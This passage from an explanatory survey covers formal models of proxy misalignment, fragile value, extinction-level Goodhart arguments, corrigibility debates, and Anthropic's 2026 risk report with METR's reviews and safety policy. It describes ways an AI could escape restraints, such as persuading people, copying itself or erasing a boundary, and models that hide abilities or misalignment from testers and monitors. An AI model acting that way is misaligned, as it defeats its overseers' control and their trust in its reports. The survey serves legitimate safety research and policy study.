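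In Neth's example, happiness can never exceed 4.32, no matter how little beauty there is. If beauty could fall to −100 instead of 0, the robot would give up another 100 units of beauty to gain less than 0.08 units of happiness, and true utility would drop to about −96.

The condition fails if the sacrifice is always worth making. Suppose that x + y can be at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the robot maximises y. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. The proxy and true utility therefore reach their maximum at the same point, even though the proxy leaves out x.

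Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. If these start at 3 and the other two at 6, utility starts at 18. It can rise to 20, when all four are at 5, but it ends at about 14.1 once the system has maximized the proxy, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the others at 0.

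This example shows the rise and fall clearly, but the loss is limited. The constraint uses squares, so a negative value counts toward it as much as a positive value of the same size, and the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. The second theorem does not strictly apply here because it assumes that the constraint function increases with every feature at every level.

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it holds when happiness and beauty both start at 2, even though the robot then raises true utility from 4 to 4.25 and leaves people slightly better off. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value, although a bad proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

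Neth's main replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some feature omitted from the proxy is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. The condition holds when both features start at 3, because a world without beauty has a utility of at most 4.25, but it fails when both start at 2. Together with the first theorem, it implies that a robot that reaches its final state leaves people worse off than they are now. It is a better condition because people can check it by asking whether any amount of what the proxy measures would make up for losing the omitted feature entirely. But like the original theorems, it concerns only where the process ends and does not show when true utility will start to fall.

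### Correcting the goal along the way

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered is to make the robot hold constant every feature the proxy omits, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true utility. They admit that this is hard to do when the set of features is large and unknown.

The other is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This does not help if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy a lot of beauty for a little happiness before anyone reacted. The safest choice is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly, people can always ask for the features that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. With happiness at 1 and beauty at 4, a little more happiness takes an eighth of the resources that a little more beauty does, so the robot should raise happiness.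 When both reach 3.32, people have to change the goal or stop the robot.

Neth objects that choosing the right features at each stage requires measuring all of them, and that people use proxies because they can't measure everything. A looser rule would be to stop whenever things seem to be getting worse and then write a better proxy, but people would have to notice the harm in time, and the machine would have to let them switch it off. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests testing systems on proxies not used in training, much as researchers test them on unseen examples. This could catch some omissions early, but only if someone has thought of a proxy for the missing feature.

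### Goals that pass a test

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines machines that have passed an alignment test. People have a value function f over states of the world, and training gives the machine its own value function g. Researchers cannot make g identical to f, but they can guarantee that it is similar in a specified way. The question is whether a machine with this guarantee could still cause a catastrophe.

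The machine's optimising power is a number k. At k = 0, the machine leaves the probability of each state unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states where g is close to its maximum. One rule with these properties multiplies each state's original probability by e^(k × g) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if every rule with these properties, in the limit, drives the expected value of f to its lowest possible level.

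Their example is a machine that controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two cases in which only one train turns, and 0 to both turning, because the trains then crash. The machine agrees about everything except the crash, which it values at 1. If all four outcomes start out equally likely, the rule above gives:

| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the machine | Expected value to people |
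|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

No resource is scarce here. All the harm comes from one wrong value, and it hardly shows while the machine is weak.

Cross and colleagues study three frameworks, each with its own type of world and test. In the finite framework, the test limits the share of states on which f and g differ. If people consider no state perfect, a single wrong value is enough for a catastrophe. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so to rule this out the test would have to guarantee an error rate below about one in a million. If people considered 100,000 of these settings perfect, the test could allow errors on up to about 9.5 per cent of all settings, because a catastrophic g would have to get every perfect setting wrong and also give a terrible one the highest value.

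In the continuous framework, a state is a list of numbers that can vary smoothly, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms. The test allows small differences between f and g anywhere, but large ones in only a small fraction of states. However strict these limits are, some catastrophic g will pass. The proof constructs one by adding a very thin spike to f at the worst state, so that this state scores highest under g. If the spike covered a billionth of the possible states, a million random checks would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time.

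The attributes framework builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the machine now values every feature that people value and can differ from them only in how it weighs those features. Such a machine is guaranteed to do no worse than the worst point on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can rise unless another falls. In Neth's example, the frontier includes the state with no beauty at all, so a machine that values beauty may still eliminate it, but only if its weights are far off. A machine that gives happiness three times its proper weight ends with a true utility of 6.23, only 6 per cent below the best possible. Beauty disappears only once the machine gives happiness 19 times its proper weight.

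Much smaller errors can matter when a machine collects rewards over time. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a large reward for reaching the real goal and a twentieth as much for each step spent at a useful intermediate stage. Reaching the goal sends the machine back to a state where it must stay for a very long time. If that stay lasted a hundred steps, repeatedly reaching the goal would earn about a hundredth of the large reward per step, so the machine would do better by staying at the intermediate stage forever and earning a twentieth per step.

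Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic goals can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. They call the spiked goal unnatural, and expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Calculating the odds would require a prior over the goals that training might produce. A prior that favours simple goals would be an obvious choice, but the odds would then depend on the choice of universal computer, which is also the weakness of AIXI's prior.

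One suggested remedy is to limit how hard a machine optimises, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the machine at the 20-switch junction wrongly gives its highest value to one disastrous setting. A perfect optimiser would choose that setting every time, whereas a quantilizer using the top 1 per cent would choose it about once in 10,500 attempts.

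### How much a safe goal has to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a stronger conclusion. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine will cause a catastrophe with virtually any fixed goal that scores outcomes. They prove this by calculating how much information about human preferences a safe goal must contain. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the amount is at least

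D / a

where a is the probability that a given outcome is attainable, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by a reflects the need for backups, since the designer does not know in advance which of the safe outcomes the machine will be able to reach.

If one outcome in a thousand is safe and the machine must reach a safe outcome half the time, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is less than many films take up. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes. They also assume that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. They relax this second assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that are safe or unsafe together, and argue that the requirement would still be enormous if similar outcomes are about equally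 attainable. Human preferences surely have more pattern than this, so the size of the requirement for a real machine is still unknown.

Like Cross and colleagues, they find that limiting the machine helps. Even a goal containing very little information can produce better results than an uninformed policy if the machine does not pursue it too hard.

### Models that could bear on extinction

The strongest form of the worry is that almost any goal people could write down would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it without limit. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) call this Extinction-level Goodhart's Law in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would have to contain to test an argument for it.

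The law concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation, which real machines may never approach. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* points out that such claims often leave unclear whether each flawed goal has its own dangerous level of optimisation or a single level is dangerous for all of them.

Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now and the Moon will move before the rocket gets there. To test Bob's argument, a model must represent the Moon and the rocket's direction, let the Moon move, and include the flight time. A model with a stationary Moon therefore can't test the argument, however accurate it is in other ways.

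The right model can still be very rough. The Moon moves at about one kilometre per second, so it travels about 75 times its own width during a three-day flight. That supports Bob's argument without detailed physics. But meeting all three conditions is not always enough, since a model could do so and still leave out the size of the Moon.

They then apply the method to an argument for extinction:

| Step in the argument | What a model needs in order to test it |
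|---|---|
| Any goal that people write down will be flawed, because ideas such as "human" and "happy" are hard to define in physical terms | These ideas must be built out of simpler things in the model. An agent with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" tests nothing |
| A flawed goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings, since it can take almost anything apart for resources | The agent must be able to change or dismantle nearly everything |
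| Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment | Some outcomes must represent human extinction |
| Restraints on a powerful enough agent will fail | At least one way round restraints must be possible |

The second step is a version of instrumental convergence. For the last step, Kovarik and colleagues list four ways an agent could get around a restraint, using the example of a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, which a model can represent only if it includes other agents that respond flexibly. It could build a helper or copy itself to a nearby computer. It could rub out the chalk, which a model can represent only if the restraint is part of the modelled world and not a rule imposed from outside. Or it could use a trick its designers did not know about.

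Two more requirements apply whatever the argument. The modeller must have tried to make the model reasonably accurate. Chess meets this requirement as a model of the game that people play, but not as a model of a medieval war. The model should also be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find a provably near-optimal strategy for each goal. Simple Markov decision processes and some forms of poker are solvable, but a full simulation of the real world is not.

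### Testing the two models

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is solvable, and its two-feature version can be worked through by hand. But it fails most of the other conditions. The modeller specifies well-being directly as a single number, rather than deriving it from modelled people. The robot can lower that number but can't dismantle anything or find a new use for it. The lowest level of well-being could stand for extinction, but the mathematics would be the same if it stood for a dull news feed. The people's power to replace the goal also lies outside the modelled world, where the robot can't interfere with it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a real robot would have to leave that power alone.

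Cross and colleagues' continuous framework does better on the first condition. If a state is a list of the positions of atoms, people are arrangements of atoms rather than basic ingredients of the model. But the machine is not made of those atoms. It takes no actions, and a formula shifts probability towards the states it prefers, so it has no restraints to get around.

The extinction claim also does not follow from the theorems of Cross and colleagues, because it is about virtually any goal, while the theorems show only that some bad goals would pass a test. Making the modelled world more realistic would not change this. Marklund and colleagues do make a claim about nearly all goals, but their general model treats each outcome as a single item with a score, so it too fails the first condition.

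### Whether the risk could be invisible

Each condition makes a model harder to solve. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, an overview of related essays, says the conditions seem to put a lower bound on a model's complexity. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that any model complex enough to test the argument might be too complex to analyse rigorously. Researchers could run experiments instead, but these might require building ever more powerful AI, which would increase the risk they wanted to measure. Current scientific methods might therefore be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI.

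The online announcement of *Extinction Risks from AI* argues that computer scientists would probably not have found the danger with their usual methods even if it were real. If that is right, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is poor evidence that it is safe. But the argument also leaves people who believe in the danger without a proof.

In the comments on the announcement, one commenter thought literal extinction was an odd outcome to study, because whether a machine that had taken control would kill everyone might depend on such things as whether aliens would pay it to keep people alive. The reply was that one can ask what a model must contain for any definition of catastrophe, so the method does not depend on choosing extinction.

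These conditions add complexity, but it is a conjecture that no solvable model meets them. Finding a model with simple rules would not be enough to refute it, because such a model may still be unsolvable. In the Game of Life, for instance, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few fixed rules. Some patterns can copy themselves, but no general procedure can predict what every pattern will eventually do. Still, solvability depends on what experts can prove, and AI systems have extended that a good deal since 2024.

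A more serious objection is that a model can be useful without meeting every condition. A model with a stationary Moon can't be used to test Bob's argument, but it could still help Alice estimate how much fuel she needs. A very simple model can also refute a claim that is too general. Neth's example with a utility of x + 2y shows that leaving out a valued feature does not always do harm.

Kovarik and colleagues accept much of this. They say a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments, and researchers might split the question into smaller ones and study each with a manageable model. They could then use Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to help explain why features left out of the proxy get worse, and the off-switch game to study whether a machine accepts correction. But the answers may not be compatible. Replacing the proxy at regular intervals works only if the robot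 allows it. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about what humans want, and a robot with a fixed proxy has no such uncertainty.

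## Norms for research before deployment

After building a formal model, researchers still have to decide how to describe it, whether to publish it and what developers can learn from it about a real system. Several norms now guide this work before deployment, which means putting a system to use where its actions have real effects. Some are only habits of careful writing. Others are expectations that a company will produce evidence of safety before it trains or uses a more capable machine, and a few of those have become law.

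### Saying what a model leaves out

Soares and colleagues set a good example in their paper on the shutdown button. They wrote that they did not expect anyone to use their techniques to attach literal buttons to real agents, and they called one of their assumptions unrealistic.

In *Corrigibility*, the theorem about low shutdown rewards describes a "manipulative" action as one that does somewhat worse by the agent's normal goal and makes a press of the shutdown button less likely. According to the paper, this description is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, an agent might put extra effort into making sure that a new sub-agent obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers and so make them less likely to press the button. That action fits the description, but the programmers would want the agent to take it. The theorem still holds because it needs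 only one action that both fits the description and is manipulative.

The paper also distinguishes its broad idea of corrigibility from its list of five requirements. In the broad sense, a corrigible system should repair a broken safety measure or at least tell the programmers about it. None of the five requirements mentions repairs. Soares and colleagues present them as a minimum because they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. Holtman later filled part of this gap with a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain the equipment it needs for shutdown.

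Statements like these help only if people read them. Turner and colleagues cautioned that their theorems did not prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power, but other researchers cited the paper for more than it proved.

### Words that promise too much

Theorists often name a formal property after the intuition that led them to it, and readers may then assume that the theorem captures the whole intuition. Holtman's 2019 paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* set off an online argument about this. Its abstract described a safety layer that "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents". Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the paper, called its claims very large and expected the paper not to fulfil them.

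Turner, who had read about six pages, argued that the abstract sounded like a claim about how real systems would behave after deployment. If that claim were true, someone could give Holtman AIXI and a goal and get a guarantee that the agent would never get in people's way. Turner thought the paper instead showed that an agent satisfies a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in certain situations. If the off switch reaches AIXI as a channel that reads 0 or 1, it is unclear how the agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

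Turner usually wrote "POWER" for the formal quantity and "power" for the intuitive idea, then argued separately that the first is a reasonable proxy for the second. Holtman thought this departed too far from normal mathematical writing, in which authors routinely use one word in both senses and trust readers not to confuse them. Holtman's paper defined six properties, five of them taken from the 2015 paper, and much of its 35 pages covers the conditions under which the proofs hold. The abstract limited the result to "non-hostile universes". Holtman suspected that the critics were hoping for mathematics that would remove all risk, which nobody could supply.

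Holtman's defence works for the body of the paper but not for the abstract, which is all that many people read. Holtman had also assumed that the field took "corrigibility" to mean the 2015 list. In late 2019 he discovered that people used the word in many different ways, and he has since tried to avoid it. Holtman later found an agent that meets all six requirements and is still less corrigible than one would like, which suggests that Turner was right to insist on the distinction.

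Capital letters are a weak remedy, though, because people remember the title of Turner's paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Stating the main condition in the same sentence as the result would help more. For instance, Nayebi's title uses the phrase "provably corrigible", but the strongest theorem covers a single round and assumes that somebody has already specified the utilities correctly.

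### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. It produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on it. The first is that research should aim to create beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence. Others call for funding for research on the safe use of AI, cooperation between teams so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and strict controls on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed the principles.

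Biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They matched levels of laboratory containment to the estimated danger of each type of experiment, and a year later the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded. The AI principles, by contrast, do not define what counts as cutting corners, specify who should judge whether a team has done so, or set any penalty. A laboratory could sign them without changing its plans, which probably made agreement easier.

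Another principle calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among AI researchers. Less than two years after the principles were published, one of the best-known safety groups decided to share less of its work.

### MIRI's private results

In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. He mainly worried that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build more capable machines before anyone knew how to make them safe. Because MIRI could not take back a result once it was public, keeping results private left it free to decide later. Soares also thought researchers would think less freely if they had to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

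The policy applied mainly to research directions that MIRI had started in 2017. Some of its theorists continued to publish, and *Embedded Agency* appeared after MIRI announced the policy.

Secrecy made outside criticism much harder. When Dewey assessed MIRI's theory for Open Philanthropy, he could draw on academic computer scientists' reviews of five papers. Nobody outside MIRI could have reviewed the private work this way, so donors had to rely on the judgement of the people they were funding. Public criticism has also improved the theories. Leike and Hutter's result about bad priors overturned earlier claims that AIXI was optimal, and Carey found that a single sign error could make the off-switch game's guarantee fail. Only colleagues can check a private result, and they may share its author's assumptions.

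MIRI said in December 2020 that its leaders thought the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. It has published little about that work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ideas were wrong, or learn much from the attempt. The danger Soares described was reasonable to consider, but progress came mainly from larger neural networks and more computing power, so publishing the theory would probably have made little difference to how fast AI advanced. MIRI has since moved to public communication and policy, which depend on openness.

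The same conflict has become more important now that the secrets concern powerful working systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used extensive private data to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers, which is close to MIRI's reason in 2018. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot check which fits best.

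Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgement. Transparency does not require companies to publish everything. A description of how a new training method works could help a competitor, while the number of dangerous actions that a monitor missed is less likely to. However, one piece of evidence sometimes reveals both kinds of information, and Anthropic currently decides what to withhold.

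### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case divides the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use into smaller claims, with evidence for each, so a critic can attack a specific step. Whoever writes it bears the burden of proof. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

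Anthropic tried something similar in October 2025, as practice for obligations it expected under its own safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned actions by the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and one from METR.

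Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, goes further. Its section on misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that the developers did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Four of them show how the argument fits together:

| Possibility | Anthropic's claim |
|---|---|
| The models have strong abilities that they are hiding | Unlikely |
| They have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
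| Known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in some contexts, leads towards catastrophe | Safeguards are likely to prevent the harm |
| Undiscovered pervasive misalignment leads towards catastrophe | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm |

Anthropic supports the second claim with its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their alignment. The fourth claim is weaker, so the argument depends heavily on the second.

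The claims also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model has severe misalignment that the tests missed, and that safeguards would stop 60 per cent of the resulting catastrophes. If the two are independent, the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8 per cent. But a model that can hide its goals from testers may also be good at hiding its actions from monitors. If safeguards would stop such a model only 10 per cent of the time, the risk is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 per cent, which is more than twice as high.

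Anthropic lists related weaknesses among the report's limitations. Models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

### METR's review

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the private version also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public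 evidence implied.

Limited capabilities can be a good argument that a model is safe, because a model that cannot carry out a complex attack will not do so, whatever its goals. But the argument no longer holds once a much more capable model arrives, whereas good evidence about alignment or safeguards might still apply. A second METR review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows how soon this could happen. It accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

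Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is not independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with people from AI labs. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. The October review partly answers this objection by showing that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but the point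 about authority remains, since METR had no power to make Anthropic improve its monitoring or stop using a model.

Cotra worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. An accountant checks a company's figures against agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training merely taught the model to do well on them. Anthropic's eight claims give reviewers something more definite to dispute, but terms such as "somewhat likely" leave a lot of room for judgement.

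### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the original debate paper, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing down enough to develop AI safely, but calls a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

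Anthropic decided that the next generation needed better alignment and security than it had achieved, so it moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It mainly wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the numbers that define it). Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. He considered six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

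The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay's effect on AI as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research during the six weeks, so progress continued.

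The group was more impressed that Anthropic has also committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This rule slows the loop in which each model helps build the next, and a developer would apply it to each new frontier model. The forecasts below assume that developers maintain a waiting period over a long time, so they are not directly comparable to a single delay.

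| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the second row generously assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement.

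Anthropic said it delayed pretraining to improve security and alignment, so a two- or three-day delay in dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of what the pause achieved. Six weeks of work could be worthwhile if it prevented someone from stealing the model, even if those capabilities arrived at almost the same time. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic improved and what standard it set for resuming. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had simply reached a natural break between training runs. Another replied that such a public claim would invite a whistleblower if it were false.

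The delay was also voluntary, and Anthropic has loosened voluntary rules before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The flexibility that allowed Anthropic to delay training in November would also have allowed it to continue.

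Lifland doubts that companies should, for now, use safety cases to decide how fast to develop AI. Given the state of risk assessment, a decision to block a model will involve contested judgements, and the AI Futures Project sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. It also thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China. A cap would avoid arguments over whether a particular model is safe, but it would not show that models built under it are safe.

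### What formal models add to the evidence

The evidence for the eight claims in Anthropic's report is mainly tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models, as one would expect for neural networks whose goals nobody wrote down. None of the claims is a theorem. The formal models in the preceding sections contribute less directly. The shutdown theorems, for example, identify a reason why a system might mislead its operators, so evaluators can look for that behaviour, but the theorems cannot establish how often a trained system will do it.

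A theorem could support one step of a safety case if other evidence showed that its assumptions held. For example, a proof that honesty is a winning strategy in debate would still need evidence that the judges were good enough and that training had found the honest strategy. Training failed to find it in Guan and Hou's experiments. The proof would mainly help reviewers identify which facts to check.

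Quantitative models play a larger part in arguments about pace. The AI Futures Project's estimates come from one, and economists have started to build others. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research on new capabilities. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Gan uses the model to study where extra computing power for safety should come from.

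Taking computing power for safety research from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also lengthens the time spent at each dangerous level and delays the benefits of the finished technology. The better source depends on how much customers would gain from that technology. If the gain is above a certain threshold, the laboratory should take computing power only from customers. Below the threshold, it should also take some from capability research.

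In Gan's baseline, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent, depending on the assumed starting figure. The model offers no evidence about which starting figure is closer to the truth. In the model, the choice between the two sources does not depend on that figure, because the threshold is the same in both cases. Researchers can use models of this type to compare policies even when they cannot measure the danger, provided that readers do not mistake an assumed probability for a finding.

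### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents.

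SB 53 leaves much of the content of these frameworks to the companies. One of the criticisms Mowshowitz lists from Calvin is that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the internal use of its models. Internal use matters because a model can accelerate AI research or misbehave inside the company before the public sees it.

Amodei wants federal law to go further. His outline would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, to submit to testing by the government or licensed organisations, and to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. It would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a significantly more capable model could help improve its successors. Congress has not enacted these proposals, so the 14-day wait remains a promise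 that Anthropic can withdraw. The norms on how to describe a formal model and when to publish one have no legal force either. California endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018, but through a resolution that imposed no duties.
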